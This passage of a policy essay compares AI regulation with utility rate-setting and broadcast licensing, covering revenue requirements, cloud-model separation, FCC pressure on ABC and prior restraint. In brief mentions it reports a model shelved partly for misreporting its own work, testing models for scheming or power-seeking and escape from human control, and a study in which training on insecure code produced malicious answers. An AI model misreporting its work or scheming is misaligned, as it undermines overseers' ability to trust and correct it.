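4. It decides the value of the company's investments, called the rate base, and the return the company may earn on them. Consumer advocates and the company usually submit rival estimates of the return that shareholders need.
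5. It adds up the costs and divides the total by expected sales to get a price.

The total is the revenue requirement, *R*:

*R* = *O* + *D* + *T* + *r·B*

*O* is operating cost, *T* is taxes, and *D* is depreciation, the part of the equipment's cost that the company recovers each year as the equipment ages. *B* is the rate base and *r* is the allowed return on it. A power company with a rate base of $10 billion and an allowed return of 8 per cent may collect $800 million a year to pay its lenders and shareholders.

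Now suppose an invented AI developer has just spent $20 billion on buildings and power equipment that will last twenty years, and $30 billion on chips that will last five. Depreciation is $1 billion a year on the buildings and $6 billion on the chips. Operating costs, including researchers and electricity, are $12 billion. Taxes are $1 billion, and the commission allows an 8 per cent return. In billions of dollars:

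*R* = 12 + 7 + 1 + (0.08 × 50) = 24

If the developer sells 12 quadrillion tokens (the fragments of text by which developers bill customers) a year, it may charge an average of $2 per million tokens. The price depends heavily on how long the chips last.

| Life of the chips | Depreciation | Revenue requirement | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years, like much electrical equipment | $2 billion | $19 billion | $1.58 |
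| 5 years | $7 billion | $24 billion | $2.00 |
| 3 years | $11 billion | $28 billion | $2.33 |

Cutting the chips' assumed life from five years to three costs customers $4 billion a year, as much as doubling the allowed return. A two-year error matters little for a power line, but choosing the assumed life of chips could be the most expensive decision in the case. The choice would be a guess, because a chip that still works may not be worth the electricity it uses once a better one is on sale. The developer would have reason to argue for a short life and then keep using the chips after customers had paid for them.

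The test year would also go out of date quickly. If the developer's chips lasted five years and nobody reopened the case, customers would keep paying $6 billion a year for chips they had already paid off. An expanding developer would have the opposite problem, because its new chips would not be in the rate base. The commission would have to hold a case every year or adjust prices by formula.

Competition causes a deeper difficulty, because a commission can cap the prices of an AI developer that has rivals but cannot promise that the developer will collect its revenue requirement. If a quarter of the developer's sales went to a rival and its costs stayed the same, the same $24 billion spread over fewer tokens would come to $2.67 per million, and the higher price would drive away more customers. Power companies mostly avoid this because a household cannot buy electricity from the company in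 the next county. To guarantee an AI developer's revenue, the government would have to keep rivals out.

### Prudent investment and plant that is "used and useful"

Commissions also influence what a company builds, because they can refuse to put an investment in the rate base. They test whether the investment was prudent, meaning the decision was reasonable given what the company's managers knew at the time, and whether the plant is "used and useful", meaning it serves customers.

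New York's commission applied the prudence test to the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island. In 1985 it ruled that the owner had spent about $1.4 billion imprudently and could not charge customers for it. The two tests can conflict, as they did in Pennsylvania. In 1980 power companies in Pennsylvania and Ohio cancelled four planned nuclear plants. Pennsylvania's commission found that the early spending had been prudent and let the companies recover it, but a new state law barred them from charging for plant that was not used and useful. In Duquesne Light Co. v. Barasch (1989) the Supreme Court upheld the law because the companies' overall return was still adequate.

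This conflict would arise constantly with chips. If the hypothetical developer's chips became obsolete after three years instead of five, customers would not yet have paid $12 billion of their cost. Customers would probably still have to pay it under the prudence test, while investors would lose it under the other test.

A similar question arises when a training run fails or a developer withholds a model. OpenAI could earn nothing directly from GPT-6.1 Astra after shelving it, and under the used-and-useful test the company would bear that loss. Under the prudence test, a commission could instead let a developer recover the cost of a model it withheld for safety reasons, which would remove one financial reason to release it. But customers would then be paying for the developer's failures, and it might train more carelessly.

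Regulators usually apply both tests after the money is spent, so the tests discourage bad investments without authorising good ones. Many states therefore also require a company to show that a large power plant is needed before they let it start construction. This would satisfy the condition that a public decision comes before the act. A legislature could apply the same rule to a large data centre or even a training run, and the commission would assess whether customers needed it enough to pay for it. Under the proposals for model approval, regulators would mostly assess whether a model is dangerous. A commission that assessed only need could easily approve a dangerous model that customers wanted.

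### When price control rewards building too much

In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed that regulating a company's profits can distort its investments. The cost of capital, *k*, is the return that investors require. If the commission allows a higher return, *r*, the company earns (*r* − *k*)·*B* more than its investors require, and it can increase that amount by increasing *B*.

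If the invented developer's cost of capital were 6 per cent, the 8 per cent return would give it $1 billion a year in excess profit on its $50 billion. Each additional $10 billion of data centres would add $200 million a year. If it needed to serve more users, it could pay engineers $1 billion a year to make its model run more efficiently, and the commission would let it recover exactly that amount. Or it could buy $5 billion of chips, for which customers would pay $1 billion in depreciation and $400 million in return in the first year. The developer would gain by choosing the chips, because $100 million of that return would be excess profit, although customers would pay $400 million more that year.

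In Averch and Johnson's model, the company chooses between capital and labour as if capital cost

*k* − *λ*(*r* − *k*) / (1 − *λ*)

where *λ*, a number between 0 and 1, reflects how tightly the profit limit binds. When *r* equals *k*, the distortion disappears. The Body of Knowledge on Infrastructure Regulation's *Averch-Johnson Effect (AJ Effect)* cautions that the result also depends on assumptions about future returns and capital costs.

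If a power company overbuilds, its customers pay for spare capacity. An AI developer that overbuilt could use the spare computing power to train a larger model. A commission created to protect customers from high prices could therefore reward a developer for advancing faster while a safety regulator was trying to slow it down. This would add to an existing race, since developers have already committed huge sums to data centres without any guaranteed return. The commission could reduce the problem by leaving training equipment out of the rate base, or by allowing a lower return on it than on equipment that serves customers.

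Evidence from electricity suggests that the distortion is modest. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis studied four decades of rate cases at American electricity and gas companies. Regulators allowed shareholders a return one to five percentage points above standard estimates of the return they required. Each extra point was associated with 3 to 4 per cent more capital, or 2 to 4 per cent in another version of the paper. On the invented developer's $50 billion, 3 to 4 per cent would be $1.5 billion to $2 billion.

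Excess returns cost consumers an estimated $7 billion a year, with a range of $3 billion to $11 billion. Most of that was the excess return itself, and relatively little came from overbuilding. Companies kept the excess partly by waiting longer to open a new case when the existing return favoured them. Commissioners also tended to round the return to a whole number, although a fraction of a point can cost customers millions. AI developers under similar rules could also time their filings, and their costs change much faster than a power company's.

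### Whether commissions lowered electricity prices

*What Can Regulators Regulate?* (Stigler and Friedland, 1962) was the first study to test whether commissions kept electricity prices well below what monopolies would have charged, as economists had assumed for decades. It compared states in the early 1920s, when about a third still had no commission. After allowing for incomes, urban population, fuel prices and cheap hydroelectric power, it found that prices in regulated states differed by less than 5 per cent from those elsewhere, and the difference was statistically weak. Stigler and Friedland suggested that customers and capital could move too easily for regulators to have much control over prices.

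George Stigler and Claire Friedland's famous result was partly a mistake. Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, reran the calculations on the original data and reported in Chicago Booth Review (1993) that Stigler and Friedland had entered regulated states as 10 instead of 1 and had used common instead of natural logarithms. Both errors made regulation's effect look smaller. After Peltzman corrected them, regulation appeared to lower prices by about a quarter and raise output by more than half. But this result was also statistically weak, so it doesn't establish that the commissions worked.

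A comparison at one moment also cannot show whether regulated states already differed from the others before regulation. Gregg Jarrell, in *The Demand for State Regulation of the Electric Utility Industry* (1978), found that the states that adopted commissions early had had lower prices and profits than the others, and that both rose afterwards. Upadhyaya and Mixon, in *Regulatory capture and the price of electricity* (1995), followed prices over time and treated regulation as a response to them. They concluded that regulators were more likely to respond to the companies' concerns and acted when prices fell. That fits Payne and Insull's support for state commissions. Stigler offered a general theory of why regulation might favour producers.

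In a 1972 survey that Peltzman summarises, William Jordan found that regulation had little effect on existing monopolies such as electricity. In industries that would otherwise have been competitive, mainly transport, it typically raised prices and reduced output. If he was right, applying price control to a competitive part of the AI industry could be worse than leaving prices alone.

### Which layers of AI resemble a utility

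Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025) proposes utility regulation for the models themselves, and cites among its reasons OpenAI's warning that its models might soon help novices create biological threats. Price control does little about that danger. The economic case depends on whether AI resembles the industries that governments have regulated as utilities. Competition in such industries tends to be weak, according to Sitaraman, because:

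- one or a few companies can supply everyone most cheaply;
- a service becomes more valuable as more people use it;
- customers find it hard to switch; or
- companies must connect with one another to provide the service at all.

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) divide the industry into the same four layers as the AI Neutrality proposal. They find serious concentration in the lower layers, though most of their market figures date from 2021 to 2023.

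Chips are the most concentrated layer. Estimates of Nvidia's share of the market for AI processors ranged from about 80 to 95 per cent. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, sells the machines that print the smallest circuits. TSMC gave Apple priority over other customers during a shortage. But chips are goods that buyers can store, resell and ship, whereas utilities usually sell services. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also design their own chips. Narechania and Sitaraman favour subsidies for new factories and a duty on chip companies to treat customers equally during shortages. These measures seem to suit chips better than a rate case would.

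Cloud computing is much closer to electricity. Cloud companies rent out computing power from enormous data centres, and businesses of every kind depend on it. Amazon had more than 30 per cent of the market, Microsoft about 20 per cent, and Google a smaller share. Building a rival is extremely expensive. Customers who leave may have to rewrite their software, retrain their staff and pay "egress fees" to move their data out. Some businesses said that even a 20 per cent discount would not persuade them to switch. In 1961 the computer scientist John McCarthy predicted that computing might one day be organised as a public utility, like the telephone system. But cloud companies still compete for new customers, and a commission would have to set prices for hundreds of services instead of one.

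Models are the hardest layer to classify. Narechania and Sitaraman expected only one or a few models to survive for each kind of use, because training is expensive and a model that learns from its users can extend its lead. The industry has developed differently so far. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share most of the market for API access, and OpenAI lost its early lead within two years. Prices for a given level of ability have fallen sharply. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the cost of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens between November 2022 and October 2024. The newest models remain expensive, though OpenAI cut Astra's standard price within three months of launch.

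Open models add to the competition. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that they trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. A developer that overcharged for an older model would therefore soon have to compete with an open model available for little more than the cost of running it.

Narechania and Sitaraman reply that open models run on the same concentrated chips and clouds as closed ones. Meta's licence for its open Llama models also required companies with more than 700 million users to ask Meta for permission. An owner such as Meta or Google can use an open product to strengthen its position, as Google did with Android, its free phone operating system. These are good reasons not to rely on open models to restrain Amazon's cloud business, but weaker reasons to control the price of models, where competition has been visible.

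Two arguments remain for treating models as a utility. One is that several companies spend billions of dollars training similar models, which Insull would have called wasteful duplication. Preventing it would call for a protected monopoly, which would remove the rivals that push prices down and give one company far more power over everyone else. Duplication in AI also differs from duplicate power lines, because rival developers try different methods and users benefit from the better ones. The other argument is that an application developer may depend on one supplier even when the market has several, as Windsurf did. An equal-access rule deals directly with that problem.

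Applications are the least like a utility. Thousands of small companies have built products such as legal assistants and customer service chatbots on someone else's model. Serving millions of users is expensive, but most of that money goes to the cloud and model companies that supply the application. The main concern is an application whose owner also controls the model or cloud that its competitors need.

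Narechania and Sitaraman would apply some utility rules to AI companies without giving any of them an exclusive market in return. This approach avoids the worst feature of the 1907 bargain, but it would give companies little reason to volunteer. Their draft, Narechania and Sitaraman (2023), included a heading on entry restrictions and licensing that the published article lacks.

### Separating the cloud from the models

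Structural separation forbids a company that provides a basic service to own businesses that depend on it. The Hepburn Act of 1906 barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced or owned, so that a railway with a coal mine could not favour its own coal. Narechania and Sitaraman propose a similar rule for AI. A cloud company could not own models or applications, so it would have no product of its own to favour. It would sell computing power to everyone, as a power company sells electricity.

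They prefer separation to equal-access rules alone because it is easier to enforce. A regulator only has to check whether the company owns the forbidden business, whereas proving discrimination requires comparing speeds, prices and early access across many customers, who may be afraid to complain about a supplier they need. They would still combine separation with equal-access rules and, where necessary, price control, because a separated cloud company could refuse some customers or overcharge all of them. Narechania's *Understanding market concentration in the AI supply chain* gives a shorter list of remedies that omits separation and relies on equal terms, common technical standards and a public cloud.

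The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing* later developed the idea into a legislative plan. It estimates that Amazon, Microsoft and Google have two-thirds of a $600 billion market. The Federal Trade Commission found that big cloud companies had favored large companies in which they had invested over smaller start-ups when allocating scarce chips. The plan combines separation with neutrality rules and a right for customers to move their data. It would also designate cloud computing as critical infrastructure, restrict ownership by foreign adversaries and require cloud companies to identify their customers.

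The plan gives the example of a customer that stays with Amazon because moving its data costs money, and so can't get OpenAI's models. The example is weaker now that OpenAI has arranged to offer GPT-6 Astra through Amazon's cloud as well as Microsoft's. Competition between clouds may therefore solve part of the problem without separation, but it doesn't address egress fees, the charges for moving data out.

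Separation would affect Google most, since it designs chips, runs a cloud, trains the Gemini models and sells applications built on them. Narechania and Sitaraman would consider letting a company keep chips and cloud together if that improved the service, so Google might keep both but would have to give up either the cloud or Gemini. Jayapal's charter framework would also separate clouds from models. Such a split has drawbacks, because companies that design chips and models together can make both run better, and investment from the cloud companies has paid for much of the computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic use.

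The rule might not cover those investments. In 1909 the Supreme Court read the railway law so narrowly that a railway could still carry coal from a mining company in which it merely held shares. If an AI law banned only outright ownership, Amazon could keep its large stake in Anthropic and still have a reason to favour Claude. The law would have to limit minority stakes too, and legislators would need to decide whether a long-term supply contract can give a cloud company the same influence.

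Electricity law also came to limit ownership. In the 1920s Samuel Insull and others stacked holding companies on top of local utilities, so that a small investment at the top controlled companies in many states. No state commission could see or control the whole structure. Insull's group collapsed in 1932. The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 forced the groups to sell scattered utilities and unrelated businesses, and limited most surviving groups to a single connected system. A price commission for AI would face a similar problem if it regulated a model company inside a group like Google. The group could overcharge its model business for computing power and recover the excess from customers.

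Public and customer ownership are further options. Publicly and cooperatively owned utilities deliver roughly 30 per cent of American electricity, and investor-owned companies deliver the rest. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest a public cloud, which would give customers an alternative to the big three cloud providers, and a cooperative cloud for research, owned by universities, non-profit organisations and government. They also imagine a model governed by its users. Members of a cooperative can vote out its managers, which gives them more control than a rate case does. But people who never use the model would still have no vote, even if it harmed them.

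Separation would not give a public body authority over training or release, because the owner of an independent model company could still decide both. Cloud companies' duty to identify customers could help with training. Most developers need a cloud for their largest runs, so a regulator could learn from the cloud company who was starting one. If Congress also required permission for such runs, the cloud company could refuse to supply a developer without it. These rules would miss a developer that built its own data centres, and separation might encourage the richest developers to do so.

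## Broadcast licences and government influence over speech

An electricity commission has little reason to care about the opinions of the companies it regulates, because they don't sell speech. Radio and television stations do, and in the United States they need a federal licence to broadcast. Language models also produce mostly text, so broadcasting is the closest precedent for a government that licenses a business and may dislike what the business says.

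### Why the government licensed radio

Under a 1912 law, anyone running a radio station needed a licence from the secretary of commerce, but the secretary could not refuse one. Herbert Hoover, who held the post in the 1920s, tried to keep order by assigning each station a frequency and fixed hours. In 1926 a federal court in Illinois ruled that he had no power to enforce these assignments. Almost 200 new stations went on the air between July 1926 and February 1927, and many drowned out nearby stations. Congress responded with the Radio Act of 1927, which created a Federal Radio Commission to decide who could broadcast, on which frequency and at what power. The Communications Act of 1934 transferred this role to the FCC.

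Congress told the commissioners to grant licences that would serve the "public interest, convenience, and necessity", a phrase it borrowed from utility law. For railways, the phrase meant roughly that customers needed another line. It had no obvious meaning for a radio programme, and Congress did not define it.

Congress also forbade the commissioners to censor broadcasts, but they considered programme content from the start. In 1930 they refused to renew the licence of John Brinkley, a Kansas doctor who transplanted goat glands into his patients and prescribed medicines over the air to listeners he had never examined. The next year they refused to renew the licence of a church station that Robert Shuler, a Los Angeles minister, used to attack judges, city officials, Catholics and Jews. A federal appeals court upheld both decisions. It held that the commission had not censored Shuler, because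 it had judged only past broadcasts and he could still speak elsewhere. In 1943 the Supreme Court confirmed that the FCC's role went beyond supervising broadcast traffic, and that Congress had given it "the burden of determining the composition of that traffic".

### How the FCC chose and renewed licensees

When two applicants wanted the same channel, the FCC had to compare them at a hearing. Under the criteria it published in 1965, it preferred owners who had no other media outlets and who would run the station themselves. It also weighed their proposed programmes, their past record and their character. In 1993 a federal appeals court threw out the preference for owners who managed their own stations, because in 28 years the FCC had gathered no evidence that such owners ran stations better.

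Existing stations faced much less risk. Although viewers gained the right to oppose renewals in 1966, the FCC has renewed nearly every licence up for renewal. The most famous exception began in 1957, when the FCC awarded Channel 5 in Boston to the owner of the Herald-Traveler newspaper. Investigators later learned that the newspaper's publisher had lunch with the FCC's chairman while the application was pending. In 1969 the FCC gave the channel to a rival group, and the newspaper closed soon after losing it.

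Broadcasters lobbied for protection against such contests, and Congress granted it in 1996. The FCC must now renew a licence if the station has served the public interest, committed no serious violations and shown no pattern of abuse. It may consider rival applicants only after refusing renewal. A television licence usually lasts eight years.

### Coase's objection

*The Federal Communications Commission* (1959), by the economist Ronald Coase, attacked the usual defence of this system, which was that the government has to choose who gets frequencies because they are scarce. Coase pointed out that land, labour and capital are scarce too, and society mostly allocates them by price. He argued that stations had interfered with one another in the 1920s because nobody owned the right to use a frequency, just as two farmers would ruin each other's crops if both could plant the same field. He proposed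 that the government define rights to frequencies and sell them to the highest bidder, who could then resell them. The public would then be paid for rights that the FCC was giving free to the applicants it chose at hearings.

He also thought that choosing licensees by merit threatened free speech. He asked readers to imagine a federal commission choosing who could publish newspapers in each town, and expected them to find the idea intolerable. When he presented his proposal at the FCC, one commissioner asked whether it was a big joke. Congress authorised auctions for mobile phone frequencies in 1993 and required them for most new commercial broadcasting licences in 1997. But existing stations kept their channels without paying, and all stations still have to serve the public interest.

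Scarcity is an even weaker reason to license AI models, since a new model does not interfere with existing ones. The chips that run them are scarce, but developers already buy those on the market. The serious case for requiring approval of models rests on danger to outsiders, which Coase's remedy of tradable rights would not remove. Two stations that interfere with each other can bargain over who changes frequency, but the possible victims of an AI-assisted epidemic can't bargain with the developer beforehand because they don't know who they are.

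### Listeners' rights and political pressure

The Supreme Court gave the strongest defence of public control over broadcasters in Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC (1969). In 1964 a small station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, carried a talk in which the preacher Billy James Hargis attacked the journalist Fred Cook, who had written a hostile book about the Republican presidential candidate, Barry Goldwater. Cook asked for free time to reply, and the station refused. The FCC ordered it to give him the time under the fairness doctrine, which required stations to cover controversial public issues and present contrasting views.

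The Court upheld the order without dissent. Justice Byron White reasoned that a licence holder has no constitutional right to monopolise a frequency that others could have used, and that the rights of viewers and listeners come before those of broadcasters. On this view, the order made the station share a privilege the public had given it. Five years later the Court unanimously struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a similar right of reply in newspapers, which need no licence.

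The justices who decided Red Lion did not know about the politics behind the case. Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, reported in 1975 that the Democratic Party had supported Cook's work. A former Kennedy administration official told him that Democrats had used the fairness doctrine to harass right-wing stations, hoping that many would find the programmes too expensive to carry. One party could therefore use the rule that gave Cook his reply to quiet the other's supporters. The FCC abandoned the fairness doctrine in 1987.

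President Richard Nixon's administration put pressure on broadcasters more directly. In November 1969 the FCC's chairman, Dean Burch, telephoned the television networks to ask for transcripts of their commentary on a speech by Nixon. On 15 September 1972, while the Washington Post was investigating the Watergate burglary, Nixon told aides that the newspaper would have "damnable, damnable problems" because its company's television stations had to renew their licences. Within four months, four groups had challenged the licences of the company's two Florida stations, and several of the challengers had ties to Nixon. No one has proved that the White House arranged the challenges. The company's share price fell by almost half, and its publisher, Katharine Graham, later put the legal costs at more than a million dollars. The company kept both licences.

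### The FCC and ABC

The FCC's dispute with ABC began in September 2025, after the late-night host Jimmy Kimmel made remarks about the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. FCC chairman Brendan Carr said on a podcast that "we can do this the easy way or the hard way". ABC took Kimmel off the air for about a week.

On 27 April 2026 President Trump called on ABC to fire Kimmel, who had joked that Melania Trump had "the glow of an expectant widow". The next day the FCC's Media Bureau ordered all eight stations that ABC owns to apply for renewal by 28 May. TV Tech's *FCC Sets Comment Deadlines in ABC License Renewals* (2026) reports that the licences would not have expired before 2028. The FCC had not demanded an early renewal in more than fifty years, and had never demanded one from all of a network's own stations at once. In its lawsuit, ABC (2026) quotes Carr's explanation: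 "If you didn't take us seriously, now you should."

The FCC gave a different reason. TV Tech's *FCC Orders Early Review of ABC-Owned Broadcast Station Licenses* (2026) quotes the order, which describes an investigation into whether Disney, ABC's owner, had discriminated unlawfully through its diversity policies. FCC rules allow an early renewal when the agency considers it essential to an investigation. TV Tech's *ABC Blasts FCC Early Station Renewal Demand as 'Unconstitutional Retaliation'* reports ABC's reply that it had already handed over more than 11,000 pages and the agency had not complained. On the day ABC filed its applications "under protest", the FCC published a notice claiming broad power over broadcast content under the public interest standard, including a ban on "news distortion".

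Disney and ABC sued in August. On 25 November Judge Loren AliKhan, of the federal district court in Washington, barred the FCC from continuing the early renewals while the case proceeds. She found that ABC was likely to prove retaliation (CBS News, *Judge temporarily blocks FCC from reviewing ABC's licenses*). She counted at least eleven times that Trump had publicly urged the FCC to take ABC's licences, and wrote that Carr had treated the president's rhetoric "as his marching orders". She also rejected the FCC's request to dismiss the suit (Lindsay, 2026, *Judge Halts ABC Early License Renewal Order*), but declined to forbid informal threats against ABC more generally.

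The ruling is preliminary and leaves open whether Disney discriminated against anyone. Three days later, Carr said on Fox News that the judge had got it wrong and that the FCC would appeal. He also said the agency was moving against broadcasters on "dozens of different fronts", as TV Tech's *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Striking Down ABC License Review* reports.

ABC has not lost a licence, but it told the court that fear of the FCC had changed its programmes, including its choice of political guests on the talk show The View and its coverage of the president. It also put one candidate's interview with Kimmel on YouTube instead of television, according to IBTimes UK's *Former Prosecutor Praises ABC for Choosing To 'Fight Back'* (2026). FCC commissioner Anna Gomez pointed out on the day of the order that revoking a licence could take years, with appeals to the full commission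 and the courts (*FCC's Egregious Assault on the First Amendment Will Fail*, 2026). This process protects a station's licence better than its independence, because the station remains under threat until it ends.

Other companies yielded sooner. TV Tech reports that Verizon, Paramount, Nexstar, Charter and AT&T all agreed to end diversity programmes to get approval for mergers. They needed the FCC's permission before they could merge, whereas ABC could keep broadcasting while it fought.

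### What a licensor could ask of a model

A developer waiting for approval of a new model would be in the same position as the merging companies. It could not sell the model while rivals were catching up. Suppose each day of waiting costs the developer $10 million, the invented figure from the earlier calculation about testing. An official who could credibly hint at a thirty-day delay could then obtain any change that cost the developer less than $300 million. Making the model more flattering or more cautious about the president would probably cost far less. The official would not need to refuse the model or put anything in writing.

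Developers already negotiate with officials in private. Altman has acknowledged that OpenAI made many changes to GPT-5.6 during its talks with the government, and the public cannot check whether all of them concerned security. The Center for American Progress warns that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's content as a condition of release. It also imagines an administration naming the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic one, a "trusted partner" with early access to new models before an election. These scenarios are hypothetical, and no evidence has emerged that officials have done either.

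Officials have, however, shown open interest in the content of models' answers. On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology that distorts models' answers. Agencies must include the principles in their contracts and can charge a supplier that breaks them for the cost of removing its model.

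A government may choose what it buys, and under the order it should hesitate to regulate models sold to private customers. But the order shows how easily a neutral-sounding standard can contain a political judgment, since the president decided which ideology counted as a distortion. The order may also affect other customers, because a developer that wants federal contracts could find it cheaper to train one model for everyone.

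In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) went beyond procurement and proposed a policy statement under its power over deceptive business practices. The FTC argued that consumers reasonably expect AI systems to aim for truthful and accurate answers, so a developer might deceive them by designing a system to pursue undisclosed ideological objectives. It distinguished such design choices from ordinary mistakes, and gave the example of a developer who alters factual answers to correct for "historical injustices". A developer could apparently avoid the charge by disclosing the design choice, so the proposal would restrict developers much less than a licence would.

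The advocacy group Free Press opposed it. Jindia, Benavidez and Wood (2026), in *Comments of Free Press*, accept that the FTC can punish false claims about what a product does, such as a chatbot sold as a replacement for a lawyer. They object that the FTC has neither the expertise nor the constitutional right to decide which answers about history are ideological. They also fear that such judgments would discourage developers from correcting racial bias. A later administration could use the same power to treat a failure to correct for bias as deception. Neither the order nor the proposal proves that the government would misuse a licence, but officials who hold the views in those documents would probably be tempted to use one.

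### Whether approving a model is a prior restraint

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, orders that forbid speech in advance. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart would have allowed a ban only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In 1979 a federal judge blocked a magazine article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar material.

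Licensing schemes can also be prior restraints, but courts allow some of them. The main precedent is Freedman v. Maryland (1965). Ronald Freedman had shown a film in his Baltimore theatre in 1962 without first submitting it to Maryland's board of censors, though the state conceded that the board would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the scheme gave too little protection against a wrong decision. Under the ruling, a censor must carry the burden of proof and can delay a film only briefly before going to court, where a judge must rule quickly.

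Mark and Scher argue that the government could lawfully require approval of AI models under rules of this kind. They list four safeguards: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The First Amendment probably protects the training algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but probably not a model's weights, which instruct a machine and express nothing to people.
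2. It probably protects a model's answers as the speech of the people who use the model.
3. Approval before release is still lawful, because officials would test for dangerous conduct such as scheming or seeking power, and would leave opinions alone. If courts accept that the rule does not depend on content, the government needs only to show that it substantially serves an important interest.
4. If courts decide that the rule does depend on content, because testers must read a model's answers about, say, viruses, the government must meet the stricter test of a compelling interest and a narrow rule.

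Mark and Scher think the government could sometimes pass the stricter test too. In Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving designated terrorist groups even legal training for peaceful purposes, without proof that an attack was coming. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat help with biological weapons in the same way, but to be more doubtful about the risk of a model escaping human control, which judges may find too speculative.

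They also set out the opposing case. A language model acts mainly by producing text, so testing its conduct often means judging its words. Training can also have unexpected side effects. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained models to write insecure computer code, and some of the models then gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects. A regulator that demanded a narrow safety change might therefore also change how the model discussed politics.

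Film censorship is also an imperfect comparison because Maryland's board banned individual films after seeing them, whereas refusing to license a model would block text it has not yet produced, including a great deal of harmless text that users want. The Supreme Court has recognised a right to receive ideas, even foreign propaganda, so a model's users would have a claim alongside its developer.

In the 1990s, federal rules required the mathematician Daniel Bernstein to get an export licence before he could publish his encryption program online. A federal appeals panel held in 1999 that the scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, but the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the judges could decide. A developer could raise the same objection to the government's export controls on Anthropic in June 2026, which were also a licence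 requirement. A developer's claim about weights would be weaker than Bernstein's, because he had published readable code for other researchers.

Red Lion would not help a regulator much, since the Supreme Court based it on the scarcity of broadcast frequencies and in 1997 declined to treat the internet like broadcasting. After Moody v. NetChoice, officials also could not defend an approval rule as a way to improve the balance of views. The law on AI models remains unsettled, but a court would probably uphold a refusal to approve a model if tests showed that it helped novices make a pathogen, and strike down a refusal based on the model's political slant.

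### Rules that would limit political use

A lawful refusal is easy to review because the regulator has to give a reason for it, but a private request that accompanies a delay is harder. AliKhan could infer a motive for the ABC order because Trump had posted his demands publicly. If he had made them privately, ABC would have had much less evidence, so rules for licensing AI models would have to ensure that such pressure is recorded.

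The standard for approval matters most. Congress already forbids the FCC to censor broadcasters, yet Carr bases his authority on the words "public interest". An AI law could instead let the regulator refuse approval only for a short list of physical and cyber dangers, as Anthropic's October draft does, and forbid it to consider anything else.

Honesty would be hard to include on such a list. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it misreported its own work, and a safety regulator might reasonably want to test for that. But a general requirement that models be truthful would let officials judge answers about history and elections, as the FTC proposal would. Congress could limit the test to whether a model accurately reports its own actions, which testers can check against computer logs.

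Deadlines would reduce what an official could gain by waiting. Automatic approval at the deadline would favour the developer, as it did with new drugs before 1962. A better rule would make the regulator ask a judge for more time and explain why it needs it. In its *Opposition to Petitions to Deny ABC Renewal* (2026), TechFreedom, a think tank sceptical of regulation, objects to the ABC proceeding partly because it has no clear end and could chill speech indefinitely. It argues that the FCC should instead bring an ordinary enforcement case over employment, or propose public interest rules that anyone could challenge in court.

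The regulator should also publish written reasons for each decision and a list of every change it asked the developer to make, leaving out technical details that would help an attacker. If the law made unlisted requests void, a developer could safely ignore a request made only by telephone. Banning private contacts like the lunches in the Boston case would also help. These rules depend on someone at the company reporting breaches, but a developer that expects to need approval for its next model may prefer to stay quiet.

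Court review has to be fast to protect a developer. ABC waited about three months from its lawsuit to the injunction. A developer that lost $10 million for each day off the market would lose about $900 million in that time, even if it won. Congress could require a ruling within, say, two weeks and put the burden of proof on the regulator, much as the Court did in Freedman.

A commission with several members would offer less protection than its supporters might expect. By law, no more than three of the FCC's five seats can go to one party. In November it had three members, the Republicans Carr and Olivia Trusty and the Democrat Gomez (Commander, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*). Gomez could not stop the ABC order, which came from the agency's staff, but she could object publicly from inside the agency on the first day and urge broadcasters to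 resist. Carr also told senators in December 2025 that the FCC is not independent of the president, and the Communications Act does not expressly limit the president's power to dismiss commissioners.

Congress could give minority members more power by requiring a vote of the full commission, with support from at least one member of each party, to refuse or delay a model. That would make it hard for the president's party to punish a developer on its own, but it would also let the minority keep a dangerous model on the market by withholding its votes. An exception for emergency orders that lapse unless a judge confirms them within days would reduce that risk without letting the president's appointees block a model indefinitely.

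## Public hearings, elected commissioners and the time they take

American regulators hear from people outside the commission through written comments and hearings, and in ten states voters elect the commissioners who set electricity prices. These processes take time, and an AI developer can release several models while a regulator decides one contested case.

### How outsiders join a decision

The easiest way to take part is to write a comment. When a federal agency makes a general rule, the Administrative Procedure Act normally requires it to publish a proposal, take comments from anyone and explain its final choice. Agencies commonly allow thirty to sixty days for comments. They can reject the view of most commenters, but a court may set the rule aside if the agency ignored a serious objection.

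Decisions about a single company often involve an evidentiary hearing, which resembles a trial. Witnesses testify under oath, lawyers cross-examine them, and the regulator must base its decision on the evidence in the record. Members of the public can usually speak at a separate session, but only the parties can demand documents, question the company's experts and appeal. Outsiders who join as parties are called intervenors, and in an electricity rate case they might include a city, a group of factories and an environmental charity.

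Ordinary customers rarely have the money or expertise to intervene, so state legislatures created consumer advocates, usually public offices, to represent them in these cases. According to the National Council on Electricity Policy's *Public Utilities Commissions and Consumer Advocates*, legislatures did this because the decisions greatly affected individual customers, who could not realistically take part in such complex proceedings. Holburn and Vanden Bergh (2006) count 31 states that set up advocates in the 25 years from 1970. Only five states now have none, and seven have more than one, according to a guide from the council (2022).

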